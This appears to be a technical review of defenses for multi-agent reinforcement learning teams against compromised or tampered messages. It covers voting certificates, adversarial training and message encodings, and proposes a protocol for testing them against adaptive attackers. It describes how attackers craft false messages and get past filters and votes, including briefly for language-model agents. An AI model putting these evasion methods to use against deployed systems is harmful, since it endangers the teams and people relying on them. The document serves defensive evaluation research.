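A scout's report that no other message supports can win if the other pairs have no common preference, but AME's guarantee never covers such a win. In FoodCollector, which has nine discrete actions, "east" can win with seven votes if the other 21 pairs are spread over the remaining eight actions. The certificate requires at least 14 votes, and two liars with 13 votes could override the scout.

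FoodCollector is a fairly mild test of this problem. A drone that sees a teammate's food sends that teammate a message, and the teammate keeps the latest message from each drone, so several drones that pass the same food can support the same direction. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, where messages overlapped less, AME was the defense that slowed down even unattacked teams.

AME can also help find the liars. With a base policy trained on one message at a time, the drone can compute the action each message would lead to and its distance from the median. In a test over 20 episodes, the messages of two hacked agents stood out from those of six honest ones. Sun and colleagues point out that removing known liars allows larger subsets. With 30 agents and three liars, the largest safe subset size is 5, and removing one liar raises it to 8. But an honest scout's message would also stand out. If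 the drone removed it by mistake and then used subsets of 8, only 35 percent of them would be clean.

### When honest drones pass on a lie

An AME certificate for a given number of false messages protects a team against that many compromised agents only if honest teammates do not repeat the false information. In FoodCollector, drones report only what they observe directly, so two compromised drones produce two false messages. In a team that relays information, one compromised agent might influence three honest teammates before they send their own messages. Four of the eight messages would then be corrupted, and no subset size would leave most subsets free of corrupted messages.

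This could happen in the digit task, where an agent's next message depends partly on the average of the messages it has just received. Sun and colleagues count a message as false only if an attacker changed it, so their count would leave out this second-hand influence. A team could avoid the problem by sending only first-hand observations, but information would then not travel as far as it does with relaying.

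Stored messages may cause a similar problem when the attacker is an interceptor. A FoodCollector drone keeps each teammate's last message until a new one replaces it. An interceptor limited to altering two messages per step could alter two at one step and two from other teammates at a later step, which could leave the drone with four false messages in memory.

### Certificates for small changes

Other certificates cover an attacker that can alter every message, but only slightly. *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (Yuan, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes one such method, CroMAC. It assumes that the attacker can change each number in a message by at most $\epsilon$, and it tracks the largest possible error through the receiver's network. If a layer computes $2m_1 - 3m_2$ and each input may be off by 0.1, the output may be off by up to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.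 For a layer with weights $W$, the largest possible error is $|W|\epsilon$.

This gives a lower and an upper bound for each action's Q-value. For example, if two actions have Q-values of 0.9 and 0.76 and each value can shift by at most 0.05, the first can't fall below 0.85 and the second can't rise above 0.81, so no permitted change makes the agent switch. If each can shift by 0.1, the ranges overlap and there is no guarantee. CroMAC's training penalizes such overlaps, more heavily when the other action is much worse.

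The guarantee is less strict than this calculation suggests. In training, CroMAC computes the bounds from an encoding of the true state, which a deployed agent doesn't have. It instead uses an encoding of its messages, which training has made similar, but not necessarily identical, to the state encoding. CroMAC also multiplies $\epsilon$ by a constant, chosen by experiment, to allow for errors in combining the messages.

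Yuan and colleagues compared CroMAC with AME under small changes to the messages. The table shows success rates in percent. The one-step attack changes every number in a message once, in the direction that the gradient indicates is most harmful. CroMAC was trained against this attack. The multi-step attack is projected gradient descent.

| Task | CroMAC, no attack | CroMAC, one-step | CroMAC, multi-step | AME, no attack | AME, one-step | AME, multi-step |
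|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway (agents must reach a goal at the same moment) | 93 | 91 | 92 | 98 | 62 | 43 |
| Foraging (only one of three agents sees the map) | 71 | 64 | 61 | 77 | 47 | 58 |
| Traffic junction | 31 | 37 | 31 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| StarCraft | 65 | 59 | 53 | 38 | 38 | 51 |

CroMAC was clearly better in Hallway, though its results varied widely between training runs. In StarCraft, AME won more often under the largest changes, 43 percent of the time against CroMAC's 34 percent. Yuan and colleagues conclude that AME's assumption that only a minority of messages are false is unreasonable for severe attacks, but they tested AME only where that assumption didn't hold. AME is designed for attacks such as a single compromised drone reporting a target on the wrong side of the map, which would break CroMAC's assumption that changes are small.

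AME's 77 percent in foraging, where only one agent has any information to share, is consistent with the scout problem because the team is small. Each of the three agents receives just two messages, so the informed agent's message is in at least half of the subsets, compared with a quarter of the pairs in a team of nine.

Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also certify small changes, but to observations instead of messages. Their method takes a vote over noisy copies of the same input. It adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each agent's observation 10,000 times and takes the action that the policy chooses most often. If the most frequent action has a probability of at least $p_A$ and the runner-up at most $p_B$, no change to the observation shorter than

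$$d = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the winner. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the certified distance is 0.128. The distance for the whole team is that of its least robust agent.

Because the certificates rely on sampling, each has a small chance of being wrong. With nine drones, 200 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, about 18 of the 1,800 certificates could be false. Mu and colleagues apply a statistical correction that accounts for how much each agent's action matters to the team. Agents that fail the test at a given step get no certificate. To find a lower bound on the team's reward, the method also explores what happens if such an agent takes its second most frequent action.

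The certified distances in two small games with two and four agents were between 0.012 and 0.038. The published table also lists 0.284, but this must be a misprint because 10,000 samples at that noise level can't certify more than about 0.2. A method with a larger certified distance could still have a lower guaranteed reward. In Checkers, at the highest noise level, one training method had a guaranteed reward of 79.84 at a distance of 0.031, while another had only 19.96 at 0.038. In the other game, the second method's guaranteed reward was −20, the same reward it earned under an actual attack.

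Smoothing could in principle also protect messages, because they enter the policy's network alongside the observation, but it would hardly restrict a compromised agent. Every number in a FoodCollector message lies between −1 and 1, so changing one number can move the message a distance of up to 2, about 50 times the largest of these certified distances.

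## Does it help to train under attack or to change how agents communicate?

Training under attack can help a team a great deal when later attacks resemble the ones it trained against. Changing the message format can protect messages from noise and tampering in transit, but a compromised agent can send false information in any format. Both defenses are built in before deployment, so the drones don't have to run a filter, keep trust scores or hold a vote.

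The evidence so far is mixed on whether training under attack helps. In experiments by Blumenkamp and Prorok, teams of agents largely recovered when they trained alongside a selfish agent, but in experiments by Sun and colleagues, adversarial training did no better than no defense.

### Twenty attackers instead of one

A team that trains against a single attacker may learn to counter only that attacker. *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents MA3C, a method that trains a team against 20 attackers that keep changing.

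Each attacker can alter every message on every link. When nine drones each send eight numbers to every teammate, the attacker must control 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 numbers per step, which is a lot for one network to learn. MA3C divides the work among nine smaller networks, one for each sender. Each network receives the same input as its sender and changes the 64 numbers that the sender transmits. The nine networks share the negative of the team's reward, so the attacker is itself a cooperative team. In two tasks, attackers built this way did more damage than a single network that controlled all the messages.

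The researchers argue that no defense may be possible if an attacker can change messages without limit. In most tasks, the absolute changes to a message must therefore add up to a fixed amount.

MA3C updates its attackers in rounds:

1. It picks five of the 20 at random and trains each a little longer against the current team, which produces five new attackers.
2. The team plays ten episodes against each new attacker. An encoder network turns the recordings into a list of numbers that describes how the team behaved.
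3. MA3C finds the existing attacker with the most similar list. If the distance between the two lists is above 0.25, the new attacker joins and the oldest one leaves. Otherwise, only the more damaging of the two stays.

After ten rounds, the team trains again and meets a randomly chosen attacker in each episode. The two phases alternate 6 to 30 times, depending on the task.

The method compares the team's behavior because two attackers can send very different messages and still cause the same mistake. In a StarCraft task where an Overseer has to guide two Roaches to the enemy, one attack made a Roach wander off while its teammate fought alone, another sent both Roaches to a false enemy position, and a third kept them from attacking. Training against only the first attack would do little to prepare the Roaches for a false position.

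The team's training maximizes its average return against all the attackers:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} J(\pi, \text{attacker}_j)$$

R-MACRL, by contrast, looks for the best defense against the most damaging mixture of attackers. An average can hide a serious weakness. A team that wins 80 percent of its battles against 19 attackers and none against the twentieth still averages 76 percent.

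### What variety adds

Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested the teams against 20 new attackers, and the table gives the success rates in percent. The team trained against one attacker also faced earlier versions of that attacker in training. The next column shows the team trained against a population of attackers, without the rule that favors attackers that differ from one another.

| Task | Undefended, no attack | MA3C, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Trained on random noise, attacked | Trained on one attacker, attacked | Population without variety rule, attacked | MA3C, attacked |
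|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, two corridors | 100 | 94 | 9 | 61 | 63 | 57 | 91 |
| Hallway, three corridors | 100 | 97 | 0 | 13 | 88 | 96 | 98 |
| StarCraft, Overseer and two Roaches | 81 | 86 | 26 | 51 | 28 | 54 | 67 |
| StarCraft, Overseer and ten Banelings | 63 | 62 | 57 | 54 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| Gold Panner, four regions | 88 | 87 | 38 | 41 | 81 | 68 | 81 |
| Gold Panner, nine regions | 82 | 82 | 30 | 48 | 76 | 71 | 76 |

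Training under attack clearly worked in five of the six tasks. In the Baneling task, the attack did too little damage to tell whether the training helped. Training under attack lowered performance without an attack by at most 6 points.

The benefit of variety is less consistent. It was clearest in the Roach task, where the rule raised the success rate from 54 to 67 percent. The gap in the two-corridor Hallway is larger, but the results there varied widely between training runs. In Gold Panner, three agents have to gather at a piece of gold that only one of them can see at first. The figures for one attacker in this task are identical to MA3C's, including the standard deviations. Either this is a copying error, or 20 varied attackers were no better than one attacker and its past versions. Five attackers also worked about as well as 20 in the smaller version of this task.

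Training against learned attackers did not fully protect a team from random noise. In the three-corridor Hallway, MA3C's success rate was 98 percent against the trained attackers but 79 percent under random noise. A team trained on noise succeeded 100 percent of the time under noise and 13 percent of the time against the trained attackers.

The new attackers were similar to the old ones. The researchers trained them with MA3C's own method, under the same limits on the size of changes to messages, and took some from early stages of training, when attackers tend to be weaker. When the changes were larger than those the agents had trained on, all the defenses did worse, although MA3C still did best in the Roach task.

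MA3C also beat AME, the voting method of Sun and colleagues. AME failed in Gold Panner even without an attack, with success rates of 23 and 0 percent, which is expected when only one agent has the vital information. Yuan, Chen and colleagues then attacked only some of the channels, which should suit AME better, but MA3C still won 81 percent of the battles in the Roach task, while AME won 60 percent. However, each agent in that three-member team receives messages from only two others, so a single false message is half of what it receives, and AME's guarantee requires that less than half be false.

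The main drawback is training time. In the smaller Gold Panner task, MA3C took 123 hours to train, compared with 30 hours for training against one attacker and 9 hours for training without a defense. Once trained, the team needs no extra bandwidth or computing power.

MA3C offers some protection against a compromised agent because the team trains with false but believable messages, such as a wrong enemy position. But a compromised agent can exceed the size limit, and adversarial training failed against Sun and colleagues' attackers, which had no such limit.

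### Missing messages and false messages

Training can also prepare teams for lost messages. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a team that has already learned to communicate. In its method, DMAC, an adversary learns which channels the team depends on most and masks them, so that receivers get nothing through them. The team then retrains under this masking and has to find other ways to share information.

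Losing a message is usually less harmful than acting on a false one. In the earlier example, one false report pulled a drone's average from 10 to 20. If that report had gone missing instead, the other seven reports would still have averaged 10. A receiver can also often detect that a message is missing and rely on its own observations, which it can't do if it doesn't know a message is false.

Relying on more channels can still limit the influence of a lie. Suppose a drone gives one teammate's messages 70 percent of the weight and those of three others 10 percent each. If retraining evens this out to 25 percent each, a lie from the favored teammate has about a third of its former influence, but a lie from any of the others has two and a half times as much. The average influence of a randomly chosen liar stays the same, so the change mainly helps against an attacker who can pick the most important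 sender. It also can't help when only one drone has seen the target, because the others have nothing to add.

DMAC's training only removed messages, but its tests, on four tasks, used random and learned false messages. This makes them a demanding test of the idea, since the team never practiced recognizing false messages. The method requires training the adversary and retraining the team, and a team that uses more channels may also need more bandwidth.

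A related experiment suggests that practice with false information is a poor substitute for practice with missing information. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attack observations and actions rather than messages. In each training episode, they split the team into two random groups and set to zero the parts of each agent's observation that reveal most about the other group. They also sometimes replace agents' actions. They then tested StarCraft teams with one unit disabled:

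| What training did to the selected observations | Battles won, eight Marines | Battles won, mixed team |
|---|---|---|
| Set them to zero | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Added random noise | 78.1% | 71.9% |
| Altered them with a gradient attack | 38.5% | 77.6% |

The team trained with missing information also did well against several attacks that altered observations or actions, perhaps partly because its training included attacks on actions. Lee and colleagues describe the extra computation as moderate. They did not test false messages.

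### Sending less information

A message that contains only what the receiver needs gives an attacker less to corrupt. Ding, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Communication via Graph Information Bottleneck*, train agents to communicate this way. Their method, MAGI, minimizes

$$-I(Y; M) + \beta\, I(D; M)$$

Here $M$ is the message information a receiver uses, $Y$ is the action it selects, and $D$ is the data from which the messages are produced, consisting of the agents' features and the links between them. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards messages that help determine the action, and the second penalizes all the information they carry over from the data.

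Suppose a drone has to turn left or right, and its teammate's camera provides three independent yes-or-no facts, or three bits. One of them is which side an obstacle is on, and the other two don't matter. The objective is then:

| Message | $\beta$ = 0.1 | $\beta$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three facts | −0.7 | 5 |
| Only the side of the obstacle | −0.9 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

With $\beta$ = 0.1, the message containing only the useful fact has the lowest value, so an attack on the two irrelevant facts would no longer reach the receiver. If $\beta$ is too high, such as 2, sending no message has the lowest value, and the team performs worse even without an attack because it loses the benefit of communicating.

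The agents can't calculate these quantities exactly, so MAGI trains with estimates. It draws each message from a distribution with a learned mean and spread, and penalizes the message for differing from a general pattern that all agents share. It also penalizes attention weights that are far from equal, which pushes agents to rely on their neighbors more evenly, much as DMAC does. But both penalties apply only during training, so a malicious sender isn't penalized for an unusual message once the team is deployed.

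In tests on StarCraft and another set of simulated games, Ding and colleagues found MAGI more robust and efficient than other methods based on graph neural networks. They consider attacks that alter agents' features or add and remove links. A compromised drone can simply report the obstacle on the wrong side. The bottleneck is designed to let this kind of information through, and it removes other details that could have exposed the false report.

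Penalizing the information in a message does not necessarily reduce the number of values sent. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) shorten messages directly in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*. They first train agents to send messages that help predict the agents' next observations, which favors richer content. They then compress each message with the discrete cosine transform, a standard signal-processing method that rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, so the sender can leave some waves out. The team still performed well when compression removed a good deal of each message. The tests covered limited bandwidth and lost detail but included no attacker, and the compression would not filter out false reports.

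### Spreading each fact over the whole message

Song and colleagues do the reverse and make messages longer, so that each fact survives damage to part of the message. Their system, Herm, published in October 2026, builds messages from random lists of 64 to 256 numbers, with a separate list for every object, attribute and value. Two long random lists are almost certain to have little in common, so the facts can be told apart.

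Herm combines the lists with two operations. Binding, written $\otimes$, merges two lists into one that resembles neither, and a reverse operation approximately recovers either list from the result if the other is known. Bundling adds lists together, and the sum still resembles each of them. An observation becomes

$$\text{message} = \sum_{\text{objects}} \text{object} \otimes \left(\sum_{\text{attributes}} \text{attribute} \otimes \text{value}\right)$$

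To report an enemy 5 meters away with full health, a drone binds "distance" to "5 meters" and "health" to "full", adds the two results and binds the sum to "enemy". It then adds similar terms for everything else it sees. The message also includes the drone's recent actions. To read the distance, a receiver undoes the binding with "enemy" and then with "distance", and looks for the value whose list is most similar to what remains. Lists for nearby values share many of their numbers, so a small error is more likely to produce a neighboring value than a random one.

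A simplified calculation shows why this redundancy helps. Let each value be a random list of 256 numbers, each 1 or −1, and score a candidate by its matches minus its mismatches. The true value scores 256, and a wrong one scores about 0, give or take 16. If noise flips the signs of 64 numbers at random, the true value still scores 128, far above the wrong ones. With only 32 numbers, flipping the same fraction leaves the true value with a score of 16 against about 0, give or take 6, a much thinner margin.

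An attacker who knows the lists can use its flips better. Two random lists of this kind differ in about 128 places. Flipping 64 of those places makes the true and false values tie, and one more flip makes the false value win. A compromised sender doesn't need to flip anything, because it can encode the false value.

The clearest evidence for the redundancy is a test that changed only the encoding. In the MAIC method, agents send each other numerical suggestions about which action to take. Song and colleagues sent the same numbers as symbolic messages of different lengths. The table shows success rates in percent.

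| Encoding | Hallway, no noise | Hallway, strongest noise | StarCraft, no noise | StarCraft, strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 100 | 20.0 | 78.8 | 16.6 |
| Symbolic, 256 numbers | 98.4 | 44.6 | – | – |
| Symbolic, 512 numbers | 100 | 85.5 | – | – |
| Symbolic, 1,024 numbers | 100 | 100 | 70.6 | 34.6 |

Longer messages withstood noise better, but in StarCraft the conversion cost 8 points of clean performance because it did not reproduce every digit correctly.

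Herm's advantage over ordinary learned messages is harder to attribute to redundancy. In a foraging task on an 11 × 11 grid, Herm scored 96.1 percent without noise and 81.8 percent with the strongest noise. A version with a learned encoder in place of the symbolic one scored 74.3 and 60.3 percent. Herm scored much higher in both cases, but noise lowered each team's score by about 14 points. The same was true on a smaller grid. In normal play, Herm's receiver combines the messages and passes the result to a small network without decoding them into facts. That network can still produce a poor output from a damaged message, even if a decoder could read the message.

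Song and colleagues also used gradients to find harmful changes, and compared Herm with a version of MAIC protected by AME's voting.

| Task | Herm, no attack | Herm, one-step | Herm, multi-step | MAIC with voting, no attack | MAIC with voting, one-step | MAIC with voting, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, map 5m_large | 67.2 | 18.6 | 33.9 | 48.9 | 15.1 | 36.0 |
| StarCraft, map 5z_vs_1ul | 79.0 | 25.1 | 58.5 | 77.8 | 6.2 | 37.5 |
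| Hallway-4 | 100 | 92.7 | 97.5 | 5.3 | 0 | 0 |

Herm's performance barely dropped in Hallway, but it lost more than two thirds of its wins in StarCraft under the one-step attack. Under both attacks on the first map, Herm kept a smaller share of its clean performance than the voting team did, so it scored higher under the one-step attack because it was already the better team without attacks. The multi-step attack looks weaker only because it had a tighter limit on how far it could change a message. By the paper's formulas, the one-step attack could move a message of 256 numbers about eight times as far.

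None of these tests included a compromised sender, and Herm's way of combining messages might favor one. It gives more weight to observations that differ from the receiver's own, since they are more likely to contain something new. Suppose that, in a team of nine, the receiver and seven teammates encode the same scene, while a compromised one encodes an unrelated scene. Herm's formula gives the compromised teammate about 25 percent of the weight, compared with 11 percent if all nine counted equally. The Gaussian-process filter of Mitchell and colleagues instead treats a nearby agent as less trustworthy when its view is different.

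The encoding uses considerably more bandwidth. At four bytes per number, a list of 256 numbers takes 1,024 bytes, 32 times as much as a FoodCollector message. The encoding needs no training. Herm has about 47,000 trainable weights, slightly fewer than three of the four methods Song and colleagues compared it with and far fewer than the fourth, which has 827,000. At first, Herm took 1.99 seconds per complete interaction, while the other four took 1.36 to 1.66 seconds. Storing and reusing parts of the encoding reduced Herm's time to 1.39 seconds.

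A receiver can decode a symbolic message, so it could check each reported fact against its own observations, which is difficult with ordinary learned messages. This check would require a separate filter, and it would not expose a lie about something only the sender can see.

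## Do the defenses hold against attacks they were not designed for?

Most defenses still help when a new attack resembles the ones they were trained on, but much less once an attacker has trained against them. The main exception is AME, the voting method of Sun and colleagues, as long as few enough agents send adversarial messages. Defenses also tend to look weaker in papers that introduce a newer method.

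### Tests by rivals

Two tests of CroMAC, which certifies decisions against small changes to messages, gave very different results. In its developers' test on Hallway, CroMAC succeeded more than 90 percent of the time even under gradient attacks. Song and colleagues tested it in 2026 and found much lower success rates under attack. In the table, the number after each attack sets the size of the changes relative to the typical peak value in a message.

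| Task | No attack | One-step, 0.1 | One-step, 0.5 | Multi-step, 0.3 | Multi-step, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway-4 | 99.3 | 16.2 | 0.0 | 39.5 | 17.3 |
| Hallway-5 | 98.1 | 96.9 | 13.5 | 70.8 | 44.1 |
| StarCraft, map 5m_large | 16.3 | 10.7 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 1.6 |
| StarCraft, map 5z_vs_1ul | 64.5 | 10.5 | 0.8 | 31.4 | 24.7 |

The strongest of these attacks may exceed the limit that CroMAC trained with. The weakest is harder to explain, because CroMAC lost 83 points under it in Hallway-4 but only 1 point in Hallway-5, another version of the same task. Song and colleagues also trained their own copy of CroMAC, and they may have tuned it less carefully than its developers did.

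The results for AME disagree even without an attack. The CroMAC paper reports a 98 percent success rate for AME in Hallway, while Song and colleagues measured 5.3 percent in Hallway-4 and 3.6 percent in Hallway-5. Song and colleagues explain that AME does not suit small teams in which every message is essential. Their zero success rates for AME under attack are uninformative because the team almost always failed without an attack.

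Yu and colleagues, who developed ADMAC, also found AME slow without an attack. In their teams of five, each agent receives four messages. At the highest attack rate, 30 percent, if the alterations are independent, at least two of the four messages are false 35 percent of the time, which violates AME's requirement that most messages be unaltered. Sun and colleagues recommend the largest subset size that keeps most subsets free of false messages. When one of the four messages is false, that size is 1, so each vote would use only one message. The test does not contradict AME's certificate, but it shows how AME performs outside the certificate's conditions, which is useful to know for small teams.

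Yu and colleagues, who proposed a rival defense, found adversarial training fairly reliable. Under strong attacks, teams trained this way finished faster than undefended ones, although they were slightly slower without an attack. Sun and colleagues had found no benefit, and attributed this to their large team and to large changes in unpredictable parts of the messages. Yu and colleagues' tests also included such changes, so these can't be the whole explanation. The remaining possible explanations are that Yu and colleagues used a smaller team and a different kind of attacker. Theirs calculated each false message separately, whereas Sun and colleagues' attackers learned over many episodes.

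*Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* compares DMAC with AME and R-MACRL. It applies DMAC to two communication methods, T2MAC and I2C, which suggests that the benefit does not depend on one design. Its strongest attacker learns to minimize the victim's reward, but it is unclear whether a new attacker was trained against each defense.

All of these comparisons come from researchers promoting their own method, and that method usually does best. This can happen without bad faith, because developers spend months tuning their own method but often run a rival's with default settings. They also choose tasks that suit the problem they set out to solve.

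### What each defense has faced

The next table shows how eight defenses were tested by their developers. A gradient attack can adapt to a defense one message at a time, if the gradient calculation includes the defense. A trained attacker can also learn over many episodes when to send false messages and which ones get past the defense.

| Defense | Attacks seen in training | Attacks tested | Could the attacker adapt? | Most liars tested | Team size | Labels or extra information needed in training | Guarantee |
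|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message filter and R-MACRL | Trained attackers | The same attackers, plus a retrained one for the single filter | Only against the single filter | 2 | 3–20 | Which messages are false, and the originals | None |
| Gaussian-process weighting | None | Faulty, naive, cautious and omniscient liars | Yes | 2 | 6–8 | None | None |
| ADMAC | Random messages and one gradient attack | Noise, the worst of ten random messages, two gradient attacks | At most one message at a time | Up to 30% of messages | 5 | The best action without an attack | None |
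| AME | None | Trained attackers, random and rearranged messages | Yes | 3 trained, 6 random | 9–10 | None | Yes, up to a set number of liars |
| CroMAC | One-step gradient attack | One-step and multi-step gradient attacks | One message at a time | Every message, small changes | 3 in foraging | The true state of the world | Approximate, for small changes |
| MA3C | 20 changing attackers | New attackers, noise, larger changes | Unclear | Every message, limited changes | 3–11 | None | None |
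| DMAC | Missing messages | Trained attackers, random messages | Unclear | – | 7–10 | None | None |
| Herm | None | Noise, one-step and multi-step gradient attacks | One message at a time | Every message, limited changes | 5 in StarCraft | None | None |

AME and the Gaussian-process weighting are the only defenses in the table that were clearly tested with an attacker trained against the finished system. Neither learned from examples of attacks, so neither could overfit to one kind of attacker. Instead, AME assumes that several honest messages support the same decision, and the Gaussian-process weighting assumes that nearby agents see similar things.

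### Five ways for an attack to be new

Most tests against new attacks change only how the attacker calculates its messages, and the new calculation can be close to the old one. ADMAC was trained on one gradient attack and tested on two others, and all three could aim to make the best action less likely. If the gradient for a message of two numbers is (3, 1), the training attack changes the numbers in that proportion, while the one-step test attack changes both equally, so the two changes are only 27 degrees apart in direction. For long messages whose gradient values follow a bell curve, the angle is typically about 37 degrees, compared with about 90 for unrelated changes. ADMAC's good results therefore mostly show that it copes with variations on a familiar attack.

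A defense can fail completely against a kind of attack it was not designed for. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an attack on trained policies that works through the behavior of other agents. CAMP, a defense against attackers who manipulate the environment, had no effect on this attack. The theory behind another defense, PATROL, assumes two agents with directly opposed goals, so it does not cover settings with more agents.

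A mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing made little difference in one study of communication among language-model agents until the attack rate passed 50 percent. *TodyComm* (2026) trained its system on either "targeted" or "untargeted" attacks and tested it on both. Under targeted attacks at rates below 50 percent, the system answered 69.3 percent of questions correctly if it had trained on targeted attacks and 69.9 percent if it had trained on untargeted ones. At rates above 50 percent, the figures were 60.1 and 49.7 percent.

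Only three of the defenses have been tested directly against an attacker that knows the defense. Xue and colleagues' single filter lost much of its benefit when the attacker retrained, and Mitchell and colleagues' weighting did much worse against an omniscient liar than against a naive one. AME's reward hardly changed with one or two trained liars.

Sun and colleagues added more liars without retraining AME's policy, and it still beat its rivals with three, one more than its certificate covers. Xue and colleagues trained a new filter for their tests with two liars, so their results show that the method can handle two but don't show that a filter trained for one liar would cope with a second. TodyComm's accuracy fell more noticeably when researchers trained it at an attack rate of 40 percent and tested it at 70 percent, especially if the timing of the attacks also became less predictable.

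**Other tasks and team sizes.** All eight defenses have been tested on more than one task. But the developers generally trained new policies for each task, so the results are evidence about the method rather than any one trained network. A trained network may not work in a larger team. In FoodCollector, each drone's observation has $7N + 30$ numbers, where $N$ is the number of drones. A policy trained in a team of nine takes 93 numbers as input, so it could not process the 114 in a team of twelve. AME's voting step would still work, because the base policy always takes the same number of messages, but the base policy itself would need retraining.

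**Real radios.** The results in the table come from simulation, usually with reliable links. Song and colleagues let every agent hear every other agent in all their tests. Sun and colleagues made the same assumption, although they expect AME to also work in partly connected teams. Wu and colleagues used physical robots, but to measure an attack rather than to test a defense. Gil and colleagues tested a defense over real Wi-Fi, but their defense checks who is transmitting and where, not whether a report is true.

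Lost messages could weaken AME's proven guarantee. Suppose two drones in a team of nine send false messages, and AME votes over pairs of messages. When all six honest messages arrive, 15 of the 28 pairs are free of false messages. If one honest message is lost and both false ones arrive, only 10 of 21 pairs are clean. That is fewer than half, so the certificate for continuous actions no longer applies. If each honest message has a 10 percent chance of being lost, all six arrive only 53 percent of the time. Voting over single messages would tolerate more losses, since three honest messages are enough to outnumber the two false ones. A drone can also replace a lost message with the same teammate's previous one, as in FoodCollector, but that message may be out of date.

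### Why a fixed attack flatters a defense

Research on image recognition has a longer record of defenses that looked strong until somebody attacked them properly. An adversarial example is an input, such as a picture, that an attacker has changed slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) got past all thirteen published defenses it examined. Most were no more robust than an undefended network.

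According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defenses were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. But developers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense, without working out how to aim it at the new one. The thirteen defenses are not a random sample, because the researchers picked them to illustrate different ideas, but they do show that a test described as "adaptive" is not necessarily a strong one.

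A gradient attack can fail because the defense hides the gradient, even if the defense is not robust. Suppose a drone rounds every number it receives to the nearest whole number. Messages of 0.4 and 0.41 both become 0, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Yet changing the message to 0.6 would turn the 0 into a 1. An attacker can get around this by ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient, then testing the altered message on the real system. AME's vote hides the gradient in the same way, because a tiny change to a message usually changes no votes. A failed gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that AME is robust. The attackers that Sun and colleagues used are a better test because they learned by trial and error, which needs no gradient through the vote.

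Randomness can also mislead an attacker. Xue and colleagues' filter flags each message with a certain probability, so a false message may get through once by luck. Suppose one false message lowers the team's score by 10 points but passes the filter 30 percent of the time, while a milder one lowers it by 5 points and passes 90 percent of the time. The average reductions are 3 and 4.5 points, so the milder message is better for the attacker, who may need many trials to discover this. To account for randomness, Tramèr and colleagues recommend that attackers average the gradient over many random draws.

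Other attacks fail because they pursue the wrong objective. Standen and colleagues found attacks that changed every action they targeted but caused almost no collisions. In the image tests, Tramèr and colleagues often got past detectors by altering a picture so that the network represented it internally much like a genuine picture of something else. A compromised drone could similarly get past Xue and colleagues' detector by sending a message that an uncompromised drone would send from a different place.

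Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own analysis. Reinforcement learning partly removes that need. Sun and colleagues point out that finding the most harmful messages is itself a reinforcement learning problem, so an attacker can learn to get past a defense without anyone analyzing it first. But training may not find the best attack. In FoodCollector, the attacker chose its messages from its own observations, using a network as small as the drones' policies. An attacker with access to the victim's observations and weights might do more damage.

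Evidence from computer security also suggests that testing against fixed attackers overstates how well a defense works. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) trained attackers against existing defenders of a simulated computer network. All of them reduced the defenders' reward significantly more than fixed attackers did. One trained attacker hurt the defenders but made less progress toward its own objective, because its training reward did not explicitly count that progress. Evaluators therefore need to choose the attacker's reward carefully.

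Attackers can also exploit the defense itself. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), attackers and defenders of robotic systems took turns revising their programs. In one match, the attacker deliberately triggered a stand-down, and the match ended in a collision. Later attacks also targeted new defenses directly. A drone team could have the same weakness if an attacker learned to make honest messages look suspicious. An attack designed before the defense existed could reveal this weakness only by luck.

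### A test for a skeptical evaluator

An evaluator could find most of these problems with seven steps:

1. Measure the defended and undefended teams without an attack.
2. Train a separate team that has no messages, instead of switching off the radios of a team that relies on them.
3. Replace one sender's messages with random valid ones.
4. Train an attacker against a separate undefended team, then use it on both teams without further training.
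5. Freeze the defended team and train a new attacker against it. Do the same for the undefended team.
6. Repeat the fifth step with two liars, three liars and so on, going past the number that the defense assumes.
7. Repeat everything with enough independently trained teams.

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) is a good model for the fifth step. It froze every network in the defended team and trained a new adversary by reinforcement learning. The adversary could see the full state of the world and the reward during training, but only its own observations during testing. Since training can fail, the evaluator should train several attackers and keep the strongest, as the computer-security researchers did with four training runs. If the strongest attacker does less damage than either random messages or the transferred attack, it needs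 more training.

Combining attacks gives a stricter score. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends scoring each image by the attack that does best on it. For a team, with $R(e,a)$ as the return in episode $e$ under attack $a$, and $E$ episodes,

$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}\min_a R(e,a) \;\leq\; \min_a \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e} R(e,a)$$

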